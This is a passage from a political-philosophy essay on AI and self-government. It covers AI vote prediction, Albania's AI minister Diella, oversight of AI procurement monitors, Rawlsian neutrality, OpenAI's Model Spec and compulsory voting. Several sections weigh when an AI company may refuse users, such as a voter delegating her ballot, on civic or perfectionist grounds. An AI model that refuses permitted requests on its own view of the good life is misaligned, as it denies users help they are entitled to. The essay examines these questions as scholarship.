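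A high rate of correct predictions would not be enough to justify replacing votes with AI predictions. Suppose that a city's 10,000 voters would elect Ana over Ben by 5,200 votes to 4,800. One system misclassifies a tenth of each candidate's supporters as supporters of the other. It predicts 5,160 votes for Ana, so she still wins. Another system classifies all of Ben's supporters correctly but misclassifies a tenth of Ana's. It predicts 5,320 votes for Ben, so he wins, even though this system misclassifies only 520 voters and the first misclassifies 1,000. Lopsided errors are a realistic danger. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages.

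Civic humanists and instrumental republicans would disagree even about a system that predicted every vote correctly. For a civic humanist, an election in which nobody considered the candidates would have lost most of its point, whoever won. An instrumental republican would ask whether voters could still inspect their predicted votes, overrule them and remove the system. If they could, and enough of them looked, officials would still have to fear the voters. Habermolt offers its users this kind of control. In the ballot case, the voter has asked her assistant not to let her inspect her predicted votes, and in the many-voters case most of the city has asked for the same.

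### An AI in the cabinet

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI public office, at least in name. Its government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use online public services, and made it a cabinet minister later that year. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the country's information society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prime Minister Edi Rama has said it will eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate bids for government contracts. When Rama presented it to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

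By late 2026 Diella still seemed to be mainly a public-services assistant. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had promised auditable decisions but had not fully explained how Diella would oversee contracts. Another minister then said that public procurement would start using AI in the autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. On 17 November Diella presented a new centralised procurement system in a video. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) quotes it as reporting over 3 million interactions with the public and help in issuing more than 160,000 documents, which is clerical rather than ministerial work.

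Meanwhile, prosecutors have been investigating the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the agency's director and a deputy. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging contracts for a criminal group in return for bribes, and IntelliNews reports that authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026 prosecutors had charged several people but indicted none, and the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development. The allegations show how much an AI official depends on the people who run it, though not that anyone corrupted Diella. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, as Anliker notes in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, so a dishonest government could influence an AI meant to check it.

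Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's contract awards. A machine that scored bids impartially would not have protected him. Bidders need courts and police to protect them when they appeal if they are to contest decisions.

An instrumental republican could accept an AI that checked bids against published criteria if losing bidders could appeal to an independent person and parliament could switch it off. The title of minister adds nothing to this and may do harm if it obscures who is responsible. Rama told the United Nations in September that Diella was meant to make the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). Diella can do that only if people can hold someone to account for it. A civic humanist would add that governing is part of what citizens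 do for one another, and that a capable machine in office takes the place of a person who could have learned to govern.

### Who watches the monitors?

An AI monitor would have advantages over vigilant citizens. It could read every contract a city signed, compare prices across thousands of purchases, and keep doing so when no scandal was in the news. Few residents have time for this, and a city that relied on them alone would miss a great deal.

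Vigilance includes finding a suspicious contract, but someone must also decide that it is wrong and make the responsible officials correct it. Officials respond to a critical report because they fear a court, a newspaper or the next election. If residents have stopped paying attention, the council can ignore the monitor's report.

The city could let the monitor act on its own, for instance by freezing payments. That would make it harder to ignore, but it would also give it power over the council and contractors, and someone would have to control how it used that power. A second AI might check the first, though it could miss the same problems. Habermolt's agents wrote similar policy opinions even when users ran them outside the site. Models may differ more when they examine accounts, but a city should not assume that systems from different companies will catch each other's mistakes.

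Citizens do not have to repeat all of an AI monitor's work to check it. Suppose it approves 10,000 contracts, of which 300 are corrupt. If volunteers examine 100 contracts chosen at random from the 10,000, there is about a 95 percent chance that their sample includes at least one corrupt contract. This works only if the contracts are public, the monitor's owner cannot influence which ones the volunteers choose, and the volunteers can recognise corruption when they see it. The last condition is the easiest to lose, because people who have left contracts to software for 20 years may not know what a corrupt one looks like.

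Rival monitors would help too. If the opposition, a newspaper and a trade union each ran its own system on the same public records, none of them would have to trust the council's. No one would oversee all the monitors, but elected officials, courts and journalists already check one another without a final overseer. Republicans also advise against treating every official as a likely criminal, since obvious distrust can encourage the corruption it is meant to prevent. A monitor that flagged every late receipt might have this effect.

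An AI system has good republican reasons to help residents, journalists and auditors watch the government, even when they leave most of the searching to it. It would have a reason to refuse if the mayor asked it to replace the city's independent auditors with a monitor that reported only to him, because residents might then have no way to learn what the monitor found, however well it worked.

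## Can either ground be neutral between ways of life?

A civic humanist might want an assistant to refuse the voter in the ballot case on the ground that taking part in politics is part of a good life. Many people in any large city do not believe this. Jehovah's Witnesses generally stay out of politics for religious reasons, and other residents care far more about music or their grandchildren than about the council. They could fairly ask why someone else's idea of a good life should decide what their software will do for them.

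### Power over people who disagree

Political liberals ask the same question about governments. The philosopher John Rawls set out their view in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He observed that people in a free society hold different comprehensive doctrines, meaning sets of convictions about how to live, such as religions. He expected them to keep disagreeing even if they all reasoned in good faith, because the evidence is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and many of the concepts are vague. He called these causes of disagreement the burdens of judgment.

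Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only if its use rests on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, which he called public reasons. Reasonable citizens, in his sense, are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them as long as others do. A city may therefore restrict a casino because gamblers' families are losing their homes, but not because gambling is an empty way to live. Rawls did not conclude that all doctrines are false or equally good.

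A law can meet this requirement and still affect people unequally. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, cite rules on humane slaughter, which may be intended only to protect animals but could make kosher food more expensive. Tahzib (2019) says in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* that almost nobody thinks a state must avoid such effects, because every law helps some ways of life more than others. But Tahzib's account of neutrality gives some weight to consequences, alongside justifications and intentions. A rule against filling in people's ballots for them would be a nuisance to someone with two jobs and would hardly affect a retired person who enjoys council meetings. Most political liberals would look only at the reason for the rule, but on Tahzib's account the uneven burden would make the rule somewhat less neutral.

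### Rawls on republicans and civic humanists

Rawls accepted the classical republican argument for an active citizenry, which he found compatible with political liberalism, but rejected civic humanism as a basis for political power. Classical republicanism, as he understood it, holds that democratic liberties are safe only if informed citizens with the right political virtues take part in politics. Otherwise even well-designed institutions will fall into the hands of people who want power, military glory or advantages for their own class. In a passage quoted in Moen's *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*, Rawls warns that "we cannot afford a general retreat into private life". He objected to civic humanism because it makes participation an essential part of a good life and so is one more comprehensive doctrine.

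Suppose two residents urge a neighbour to come to a council meeting. One says that if nobody goes, property developers will run the council. The neighbour may prefer to stay at home with a novel, but she can see that this gives her a reason to go. The other says that people who never go to meetings lead lesser lives, and she can reasonably reject that. An AI company could similarly refuse a request either to stop a few people from taking control of government or because it believes that taking part in politics makes a life better. A political liberal would object only to the second reason.

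Rawls thought self-government had value beyond protection. Moen points to a passage in *A Theory of Justice* where Rawls compares citizens to a ship's passengers, who sensibly let the captain steer because he knows more and wants to arrive safely as much as they do. Rawls thought the comparison was limited. He argued that political liberties also strengthen people's sense of their own worth and widen their moral outlook, and that people without them become "estranged and isolated". In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) likewise calls it a misunderstanding to think that political liberalism can use only instrumental ideas of the good. So a resident could object to an excellent budget machine because it denies her a say, without claiming that politics is the highest human activity.

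This makes it harder to separate the two views. *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism* argues that a more coherent version of Rawls's theory would greatly weaken his distinction between republicanism and civic humanism. It also questions how a commitment to shared civic life could undermine civic unity, as Rawls feared comprehensive doctrines would. But such a commitment could divide a city if it led officials to tell residents who avoid politics for religious reasons that their lives were deficient. Rawls can defend his distinction between republicanism and civic humanism by distinguishing having a say from using it. A resident can draw self-respect from having a vote that counts as much as anyone else's, even if she never goes to a meeting.

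### Strong, moderate and weak principles

Rawls's distinction concerns two particular views. Lovett and Whitfield ask more generally how far republicans can favour some ways of life over others. They treat republicanism as any political doctrine that gives a central place to minimising domination, as far as this is feasible. They then define three perfectionist principles and two neutrality principles:

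- **Strong perfectionism:** There is one correct conception of the good. Public policy should encourage lives based on it and discourage all others.
- **Moderate perfectionism:** One conception is best, some are less good but acceptable, and others are bad. Policy should encourage the best and discourage the bad.
- **Weak perfectionism:** Some conceptions are bad and the rest are acceptable. Policy should discourage the bad ones.
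- **Strong neutrality:** Policy should never aim to encourage or discourage particular plans of life.
- **Moderate neutrality:** Policy should never aim to encourage lives based on one particular conception without leaving people a reasonable range of choice.

The table gives Lovett and Whitfield's view of which principles are compatible.

| | Strong neutrality | Moderate neutrality | Minimising domination |
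|---|---|---|---|
| Strong perfectionism | Incompatible | Incompatible | Probably incompatible |
| Moderate perfectionism | Incompatible | Incompatible | Compatible, if the favoured life does not promote domination |
| Weak perfectionism | Incompatible | Compatible | Compatible, and republicans must accept at least one such principle |

A government that encouraged the best life but left people several acceptable alternatives would be following moderate perfectionism, yet it also seems to satisfy moderate neutrality as Lovett and Whitfield word it. They treat the two as incompatible, so they presumably mean that a moderately neutral government must not single out any one conception of the good to encourage.

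A company that refused to fill in ballots because political lives are the best lives would be acting on at least a moderate perfectionist principle. Refusing to help anyone who wanted to be other people's master would require only a weak perfectionist principle. In the charter case, the company can refuse the mayor without judging how he lives, because it can object to what his rule would do to the residents.

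### What republicans can rule out

Republicans must accept some weak perfectionism because they oppose domination. They cannot treat a way of life that subjects other people, such as a slaveholder's, as acceptable, so they have reason to discourage it. They remain neutral between all ways of life that do not involve dominating anyone. Lovett and Whitfield's harder question is whether republicans have grounds for rejecting stronger kinds of perfectionism.

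To answer it, they consider two doctrines that both combine minimising domination with encouraging active political participation and civic virtue. The first also discourages every other plan of life, while the second discourages only those that involve dominating people.

Any perfectionist policy assumes that people can judge which lives are better, that the government can influence how people live, and that no moral constraint forbids it to try. Lovett and Whitfield find the second assumption easy to defend, since incentives clearly change behaviour. On the third, they think the aim of minimising domination itself imposes constraints. A government must not give itself so much arbitrary power that it creates more domination than it removes, or promote one way of life so eagerly that people who live differently become outcasts, because employers and other private parties could then dominate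 them.

These constraints probably rule out the doctrine that discourages all non-political lives, since it would need an intrusive state and would make outcasts of people unsuited to politics. They do not rule out the milder doctrine. For example, a city could pay residents a small allowance for attending council meetings without needing new police powers or making outcasts of those who stayed at home.

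Republicans might still reject the milder doctrine by appealing to the burdens of judgment. If people cannot reliably rank a political life above a monastic one, a city should not try. Lovett and Whitfield think republicans cannot use this argument, because they usually defend non-domination as a necessary condition of human flourishing, which is itself a claim about the good. Republicans therefore have to give up their main argument for non-domination or accept that some moderate perfectionism may be consistent with their theory, even though the theory commits them only to weak perfectionism.

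The argument about flourishing overlooks a more limited view. Someone can doubt that anybody knows how to rank a monk's life against a councillor's and still be sure that slavery would ruin either. Rawls himself relied on a short list of goods that people need whatever else they want, and Moen notes that Pettit calls republican freedom a "gateway good" because promoting it also promotes other valuable things. A republican can hold a limited view of this kind and still appeal to the burdens of judgment against fuller rankings of ways of life. But the aim of minimising domination does not require her to do so. A company therefore does not show that its refusals are neutral by calling them republican.

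### Do Pettit and Rawls really disagree?

Pettit wants his theory to be neutral. Moen (2023), in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism*, quotes his description of republican freedom as "a neutral political ideal". For Pettit, institutions should serve people's common interests, those a person could declare in public without embarrassment because they are compatible with treating others as equals. Rawls's public reasons likewise come from people who are willing to treat others as equals.

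In his paper on terms of confusion, Moen argues that the two theories are the same in substance. He uses a method from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which each side restates its position without the disputed word. Suppose two people disagree about whether a woman told a lie. Without the word "lie", one says that she said something false, and the other says that she said something false but believed it. If they agree about what happened, they were disagreeing only about the word.

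Moen applies this to "domination", "political conception of justice" and other key terms. In the end, both theories require the state to give everyone the resources and protection they need to use their basic liberties, and require citizens to keep the state to this task as far as their different ways of life allow. Pettit has objected that a society could satisfy Rawls's principles merely because its powerful members generally show goodwill. Moen replies that the principles already require institutions that secure people's liberties, and that Rawls expects as much vigilance from citizens as Pettit does.

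However, the restatement may have lost something. Pettit says institutions must protect people "robustly", even if the powerful became less kind. Moen instead requires institutions to be reliable enough for citizens to feel confident that they can use their liberties. After 30 years of fair automated budgets, residents might feel entirely confident, but Pettit would still say that the machine or its makers dominated them. The difference matters less in the charter case, because Rawls also counts political liberties as basic and wants people to be able to use them effectively, and residents can do little with a vote for a council that no longer controls its own budget.

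If Moen is right, neutrality limits how much republicans can ask of citizens. Pettit asks people to speak up when "the red lights go on", but not to go out looking for problems. In a 2023 article, Moen argues that republicans who want a more active citizenry have to give up neutrality and promote a doctrine that covers the whole of how people live, which he calls comprehensive republicanism. He accepts that it might be unworkable in a society with many ways of life, and Pettit fears that attempts to reshape people's preferences would cause more arbitrary interference than they prevented. But Moen thinks comprehensive republicans could still use their ideal to criticise liberal societies.

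The philosopher Paul Weithman has doubted that a purely political republicanism can sustain the virtues it needs. In the earlier example of a city that needs 2,000 attentive voters and has 3,000, a neutral argument explains why the city needs such voters, but it gives each of them little reason to keep reading council papers when there are 1,000 to spare. Someone who thinks civic life is worthwhile in itself has a reason to continue anyway. A neutral republic may therefore depend on people whose reasons for taking part it cannot officially endorse. Its neutrality is still coherent, since a state can benefit from the kindness of religious volunteers without adopting their religion. But a company with strictly neutral reasons for its refusals cannot expect those reasons to inspire much civic spirit.

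### Perfectionism without force

Quong thinks perfectionism is disrespectful even when governments follow Raz's recommendation and promote good lives without coercion. As Lovett and Whitfield summarise his objection, perfectionism is necessarily paternalistic, because it implies that citizens will fail to act in their own interests unless someone intervenes.

The objection applies even to a gift. Suppose a city gives every resident a $50 voucher for classes on how local government works. Nobody has to attend, but the city could have given residents $50 in cash. If it chose the voucher because it expected them to spend cash badly, it acted on a low opinion of their judgment. Quong also charges that non-coercive perfectionism can be manipulative. The city lowered the price of the classes to get residents to choose them, though the classes are no better than before. This is awkward for Raz,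 who regards manipulation as an invasion of autonomy. He also regards taxation as coercive, and taxes would pay for the vouchers.

Perfectionists can reply that the voucher need not express distrust. The classes might be affordable only if hundreds of people enrolled, in which case no resident could get them by spending her own $50. Raz's collective goods raise the same problem on a larger scale, since nobody can buy a culture of public debate for herself. This reply works best for goods that residents already want. If the city hopes to interest people who would rather have the cash, Quong's objection still largely applies.

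Steven Wall defends a restricted neutrality, in which the state should be neutral between ideals of life that reason cannot rank but may favour better ideals over worse ones. On this view, the state should not favour councillors over violinists, but it could favour both over people who spend every evening at a slot machine. This makes perfectionism less partisan, but it would not help a company that wants to encourage voting in particular unless the company can show that a life with politics is better than one devoted to music.

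Tahzib argues that states have a duty to promote good lives, not just permission. He uses this to answer Matthew Kramer, who compares perfectionist governments to a village busybody handing out homemade fudge to inspire her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib replies that Kramer assumes what he needs to prove, because a government that has a duty to promote good lives is minding its own business. A schoolteacher who corrects a child's spelling is not a busybody, although a stranger on a train who did so might be. This reply is much less useful to an AI company, since even Raz assigned the duty to governments partly because of their special role. Kramer's comparison therefore applies more to a company that promotes civic life than to a state.

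Tahzib also outlines a "political perfectionism" that would promote good lives on terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. He supports this requirement because it makes a valuable kind of friendship possible between citizens. His proposal shows that perfectionism and public justification need not exclude each other, but much depends on which judgments about good lives meet the requirement. Claims about honesty and courage, which are useful both at home and in politics, are more likely to meet it than the claim that everyone should vote in person.

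### Does neutrality bind a private developer?

Public reason limits the use of political power. Rawls applied it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and left churches, universities and other private associations free to act on their own doctrines. A Catholic publisher, for example, may turn down a book because it is irreligious. On this view, an AI company could openly build an assistant for civic humanists, much as a magazine can have a political outlook.

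Political liberals also disagree about which decisions public reason covers. Rawls focused on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, while Quong thinks public reason should apply to all political decisions. A company's rule about ballots is not a political decision in the ordinary sense, so neither version directly applies to it. But the rule may concern constitutional matters more directly than most laws do. A decision about whether an AI will help abolish judicial review of a city's budget concerns how citizens control their government, even if a private company makes that decision.

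The case for exempting companies is weaker for a company whose product is hard to avoid. If most public services and workplaces relied on one assistant, its rules would shape people's lives much as laws do, but those people would have no vote on them. A city that accepted objections to building plans only through its official assistant, as in the earlier example, would be exercising political power through it. The city would then owe residents reasons they could all accept, even if the company had written the assistant's rules.

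A company might also adopt neutrality voluntarily. If it offers an assistant to people of every religion and political party, it implies that it will not try to convert them. It may still refuse to help with a crime, since all of them could expect that. But if it withheld ordinary help because it thought users should take more interest in politics, they would have grounds for complaint even if Rawls's theory did not apply.

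### OpenAI's two commitments

OpenAI has promised both to protect civic participation and to keep its models from acting on their own ideas of the public good. The first promise appears in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. The document begins with "red-line principles" that apply to all uses of the models. Under one of these, humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. OpenAI adds that it will not allow its models to be used for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes".

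The company has since revised the document. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the following spring, still included the red-line principles in its description of the document.

In that explanation, published in March 2026, OpenAI says that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by their authority, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it says it wants to avoid because it values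 human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

A political liberal would recognize much of this reasoning. OpenAI has its own version of the burdens of judgment: it argues that greater intelligence cannot settle such questions by itself, since models often face situations with no single moral answer that everyone could agree on. It also says it expects AI to become a basic technology, like the infrastructure of the internet, and therefore tries to impose few rules that nobody can override.

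The two commitments are in tension because someone has to decide what erodes civic participation. A model that decided this for each request would come close to acting on its own view of the public good. OpenAI can reduce the tension by deciding what its commitment requires and writing rules for its models to apply. People can then read the rules and object to them, which they could not easily do if each refusal depended on a model's private judgment.

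But a company cannot write a rule for everything. Suppose the mayor asks a model to draft his charter amendment, and no rule mentions a city's budget or the powers of its courts. OpenAI says its non-overridable rules are mostly meant to prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm, law-breaking and interference with the chain of command. A lawful amendment might involve none of these. OpenAI also says the opening statement of its goals should help to resolve ambiguity in how the rules apply, but that is little help to a model when no rule applies.

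In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should provide one without first demanding an ethical justification. By analogy, the model would probably draft the mayor's amendment, perhaps pointing out its effects. The analogy is imperfect, since smokers choose to buy cigarettes and the residents have not chosen to lose control of their budget. But if models are to leave such distinctions to OpenAI, the company would have to keep its civic commitment in some other way. It could add a rule about plans that end public control of government, or enforce its usage policies against customers who pursue them.

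The ballot case raises a different problem, because OpenAI uses "autonomy" in more than one sense. It says it wants to maximise users' autonomy, which here means their ability to use and customise the assistant as they like, and the voter is asking for exactly that. Her single ballot also does little to erode participation in civic processes. The erosion could be serious if most of a city used the same service, but it wouldn't be visible in any one conversation. The company can count such requests, so its promise makes more sense as a commitment about the service it offers than as an instruction to the model to judge each voter.

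### Reasons that people could share

The republican ground is fairly easy to restate without relying on a contested view of the good life. A company could tell the residents, "Whatever you want from life, you may one day need to challenge a decision that harms you. This rule would take that power away from all of you." A religious resident may need that power if the budget AI closes the road to her temple, and a violinist may need it if the AI closes the concert hall. Even someone who hates politics wants a court to hear her if the city takes her house by mistake.

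Some people would reject even this. A member of a strict religious community might believe that good people submit to a rightful ruler and never contest his decisions. A political liberal can answer that the believer is free to submit, but that making her neighbours submit is not a fair term of cooperation. The restated reason works well in the charter case and against any permanent transfer that would bind people who haven't agreed to it. It also gives a company some reason to refuse in the many-voters case, for the sake of residents who still choose for themselves.

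Republicans mainly lose the ability to ask for more than a secure power of the people to control their government. A company whose only reason is to protect that power cannot tell the voter in the ballot case that she would be better off paying attention. It also cannot count a general decline of interest in politics as a loss if that power remains secure.

The perfectionist ground must change more to become neutral. Someone who thinks a life of obedience is as good as an autonomous one could reasonably reject Raz's version. A neutral version would be that many people have built their lives around being jurors, organisers or active citizens, that others may want to do so later, and that everyone should have a fair chance to take up these roles. People who don't want these roles could accept this argument, just as people who never borrow books can accept a similar one for a public library.

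But saying that people should have a fair chance to do something is a weaker claim than saying that it is valuable. Family farmers have built their lives around farming, and members of a bowling club may care about their club more than most people care about the council. Raz can try to show that citizenship is more valuable than these activities, or that no other activity can take its place. The neutral version needs another reason to give citizenship priority. The obvious one is that everyone's other liberties depend on active citizens, but that is the republican ground.

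Rawls's remarks about self-respect may still give the neutral version an argument of its own. Residents ruled by an impartial machine could say that having no say in common decisions damages their sense of their own worth, whatever they want to do with their lives. Many might agree, including some who seldom vote, but others might feel no such damage and welcome the free time. A perfectionist could tell them that they were missing part of a good life, while a company committed to neutrality could point only to the neighbours who still wanted a say.

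## Do compulsory voting and other civic duties offer a precedent?

Democracies already limit what people may do with their civic powers. Australia penalises citizens who don't vote, most democracies ban the sale of votes, and courts can fine people who ignore a jury summons. If legislatures can justify these laws without deciding what is good for each citizen, AI companies might be able to justify protective refusals in the same way.

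### Compulsory voting in Australia

Australian federal law makes voting the duty of every elector. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Compulsory voting in Australia* (2006) explains that an elector must collect a ballot paper, mark it in a booth and put it in the ballot box. Courts have held that having her name crossed off the list is not enough, contrary to popular belief. But because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell whether she left the paper blank.

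The Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral Backgrounder* describes how courts have interpreted the "valid and sufficient reason" an elector needs for not voting. Illness counts, as does stopping on the way to save a life. The law also excuses anyone who believes she has a religious duty not to vote, but it makes no exception for other conscientious objectors. In 1926 the High Court ruled against a socialist whose party forbade him to vote for supporters of capitalism. In 1981 a Canberra man told a magistrate that he had arrived in the city about a week before an election and knew nothing about any of the 24 candidates. The magistrate accepted this excuse, but a higher court did not. Its chief justice said the law did not require electors to express a true preference.

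The penalty for failing to vote in Australia is A$20, or up to A$330 if the case goes to court. After the 2025 election, the electoral commission sent notices to about 1.3 million people. By May 2026, 207,000 had paid, 250,000 had given an acceptable reason, and 710,000 had not replied in time, according to Xinhua's *Over 200,000 Australians fined for failing to vote in 2025 election* (2026).

Australia's Parliament made voting in federal elections compulsory in 1924, after turnout had fallen from more than 71 percent in 1919 to 59.4 percent in 1922. Turnout rose to 91.4 percent at the next election, in 1925. In 2025 it was 90.7 percent of enrolled voters, or 89.0 percent of everyone eligible, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Participation in the 2025 federal election*. About 5.6 percent of lower house ballots were invalid, so roughly 84 percent of eligible Australians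 cast a valid vote for that house.

### Why make people vote?

One justification for compulsory voting is that it solves a collective action problem. Since a single vote almost never decides an election, someone who wants high turnout can still reasonably leave voting to others. A law changes everyone's behaviour at once. Like a fishing quota, such a law need not be paternalistic, because each citizen benefits mainly from what it makes other people do.

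A second justification is equal influence. When turnout falls, poorer and less educated people usually stop voting first, and politicians have less reason to care about them. Schäfer (2011), in *Republican Liberty and Compulsory Voting*, reports that when the Netherlands abolished compulsory voting in 1970, turnout fell from 95 percent at the previous general election to 79 percent at the next. Differences in turnout between social groups, which had rarely exceeded five percentage points, widened to between ten and twenty. Klemperer (2026), in *Why the National Commission on Electoral Reform must consider compulsory voting*, makes a similar case for Britain, where barely half of eligible adults voted at the last general election. Klemperer argues that governments have protected pensioners and homeowners, who vote in large numbers, at the expense of younger and poorer people.

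Making poor people vote for the benefit of poor people need not be paternalistic. A poor tenant gains almost nothing from her own vote but may gain a good deal from the votes of thousands of other tenants. The law would be paternalistic toward her if its purpose were to stop her from neglecting her own interests.

Republicans add that compulsory voting protects people from domination. Heather Lardy's *Is there a Right not to Vote?* (2004) argues that people who claim a right not to vote misunderstand the right to vote, because active participation is central to it. On Lardy's republican view, officials can safely ignore people who don't vote, so non-voters risk falling under power they do not control. Provided it is not arbitrary, a law requiring them to vote interferes with them without dominating them. Hill's *Republican democracy and compulsory voting* (2015) says that Pettit asks only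 that citizens have the opportunity to vote, but argues that his republic needs them to use it, because elections can rouse the public that is supposed to challenge the government. In an earlier essay that Schäfer quotes, Pettit supported compulsory attendance at the polls because politicians would then have to appeal to every section of the community. Schäfer points out that this argument is not paternalistic, since its aim is to make government serve common interests.

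Finally, voting might improve the voter. Sandel thinks taking part in self-government develops abilities, such as judgment and deliberation, that would otherwise lie dormant. Schäfer knows of no civic humanist who has endorsed compulsory voting, and notes that civic humanists usually prefer more demanding practices, such as neighbourhood assemblies. But they could support it as a first step if people who had to vote became more interested in politics. This justification is paternalistic if the state improves voters for their own good, but not if it does so for everyone's sake, which is also one reason it makes children go to school.

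### Objections to compulsion

Brennan and Hill take opposite sides in *Compulsory Voting*. Jason Brennan, a philosopher, calls compulsory voting a petty violation of liberty. He also argues that the typical non-voter is less informed, less rational and more biased than the typical voter, so forcing everyone to vote could produce worse governments. Hill considers the law a reasonable demand with clear benefits. In a later paper, *Compulsory Voting in Australia* (2018), Hill argues that the liberty objection succeeds only if the freedom to stay away from the polls matters more than all the democratic values that compulsion can serve, including political equality and limits on the power of elites.

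Brennan's point about competence goes too far as a defence of voluntary voting, because it also counts against the many ill-informed people who vote by choice, and few democrats want to discourage them. It also doesn't support a refusal in the ballot case. If the trouble with reluctant voters is that they know too little, one who relies on a well-informed assistant might do less harm than one who guesses.

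Lever (2010), in *Compulsory voting*, replies to the argument that non-voters free-ride on voters. She argues that citizens have no duty to promote their own interests, and that their duties to others do not generally require them to vote. Someone who runs a food bank may do more for her neighbours than someone who votes every three years. A defender of compulsion can answer that the law may require one simple contribution from everyone, as a town may require every household to clear the snow from its pavement. But even if citizens had a duty to vote, it would not follow that the state may enforce it. A man who has promised to attend his friend's wedding ought to go, but nobody may force him to. Penalties for not voting can also escalate. Schäfer mentions Lever's example of an Australian woman who spent a day in jail for refusing to pay her fine.

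Lever also doubts that compulsion helps people who don't vote because they feel politics has nothing to offer them. High turnout might merely hide their discontent. They can still hand in a blank ballot, but officials may find blank ballots hard to interpret. Of the invalid ballots for Australia's lower house in 2001, 22 percent were blank and 34 percent had only the number 1 on them, probably because voters didn't realise they had to number every candidate.

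Republicans themselves might object that vigilance is what protects people, and that a citizen can be vigilant without voting. She might follow the council closely, see nothing that needs correcting and stay at home, or she might decide that a protest or lawsuit would work better than a vote. This is a good reason to doubt that republicans must favour compulsory voting, but officials can't see people watching quietly at home and may take their silence for indifference.

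### Does compulsion make better citizens?

The best evidence comes from places where compulsory voting applied to some people but not to others like them. The Swiss canton of Vaud made voting in federal referendums compulsory for much of the twentieth century, while most other cantons did not. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) found that the law raised turnout by 30 percentage points. The effect disappeared soon after abolition, so decades of compulsory voting did not produce a lasting habit. Related kinds of political participation rose only slightly while the law was in force and fell back at once when it ended.

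Some Austrian states also introduced compulsory voting temporarily. *Compulsory Voting, Voter Turnout and Asymmetrical Habit-formation* (2017) compares towns on either side of a border between two states with different rules. Compulsion increased turnout by 3.4 percentage points, and turnout fell back to its old level once compulsion ended.

In Brazil, people may vote at 16 and must vote at 18. People who turn 18 just before an election are much like those who turn 18 just after it, except that only the first group has to vote. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups at later elections, using a method called regression discontinuity. *Is compulsory voting habit-forming?* finds no evidence that the law creates a habit. The law does increase turnout among people who have to vote for the first time, perhaps because campaigns target them, but the increase fades as they get older. Compulsory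 voting also seems to do little for young Brazilians' political knowledge, though there are signs that it leads some of them to watch more television news. The comparison is weakened because some young people wrongly think that their age in the election year determines whether they must vote, which blurs the difference between the groups.

Compulsion does not always make turnout more equal either. Cepaluni and Hidalgo (2016), in *Compulsory Voting Can Increase Political Inequality*, used records on 140 million Brazilians and found that compulsory voting widened the turnout gap between more and less educated people. The penalties may explain this, because they matter more to people who expect to want a passport or a government job. Brazilians who neither vote nor settle the matter afterwards can have trouble getting either one.

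These results weaken the argument that compulsion improves the voter, but they do not affect the argument from collective action. A fishing quota can save the fish without making anyone care about conservation, so long as it stays in force. By the same reasoning, an AI company should not expect its refusals to turn bored voters into keen citizens, but the refusals might still protect a city's self-government even if people voted for themselves only because no assistant would do it for them. The comparison with Australia is loose, however, because Australians must vote even without an assistant, while voters in most other countries may stay at home.

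### Secrecy that nobody may waive

Compulsory voting makes people use a power, but rules that stop people from giving up a power or a protection are closer to the ballot case. Ballot secrecy is one such protection. Australian law requires a voter to go alone into an empty compartment to mark her ballot. Another person may help her only if she satisfies the official in charge that she cannot vote unaided because she is illiterate, physically incapacitated or visually impaired. A healthy, literate adult may not have her husband fill in her ballot at the polling place, even if she freely chooses it.

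The law doesn't let a voter give up the secrecy of her ballot, because her secrecy protects other voters. Suppose an employer wants Ben to win an election, and 60 of his 100 workers vote for Ben and 40 for Ana. If workers can't prove how they voted, he doesn't know whom to punish. If they may show him their marked ballots and one of Ben's supporters does so, the chance that any worker who hasn't shown a ballot voted for Ana rises only from 40 percent to 40.4 percent. Once 50 of Ben's supporters have shown theirs, it is 80 percent. The last ten then have a strong reason to show their ballots too, even if they would rather keep them private. Once they do, the employer knows how the other 40 voted without having threatened anyone.

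Delegating votes to AI could create similar pressure. An employer might invite workers to let an assistant of his choosing fill in their ballots, and then notice who declined. The voter in the ballot case could not tell him how she had voted, since she doesn't know, but she could prove that she had handed her vote to a particular assistant. If many of her colleagues did the same, those who kept their votes would stand out. So an AI company can have a reason other than her own good to refuse her. That reason can apply even if most of a city does not delegate, because the pressure could work within one factory or one family.

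The reason is only as strong as the danger, and a narrower rule might deal with that danger. An assistant could refuse to vote under instructions written by someone other than the voter, or could keep her use of the service secret. Legislatures also accept some risk to secrecy for convenience. Australia lets people vote by post if they are ill, travelling or far from a polling place, even though their families could watch them fill in the ballot. Estonia, which allows online voting, deals with the risk by letting a voter who has been pressured vote again later and counting only her last vote.

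### Selling a vote and lending one

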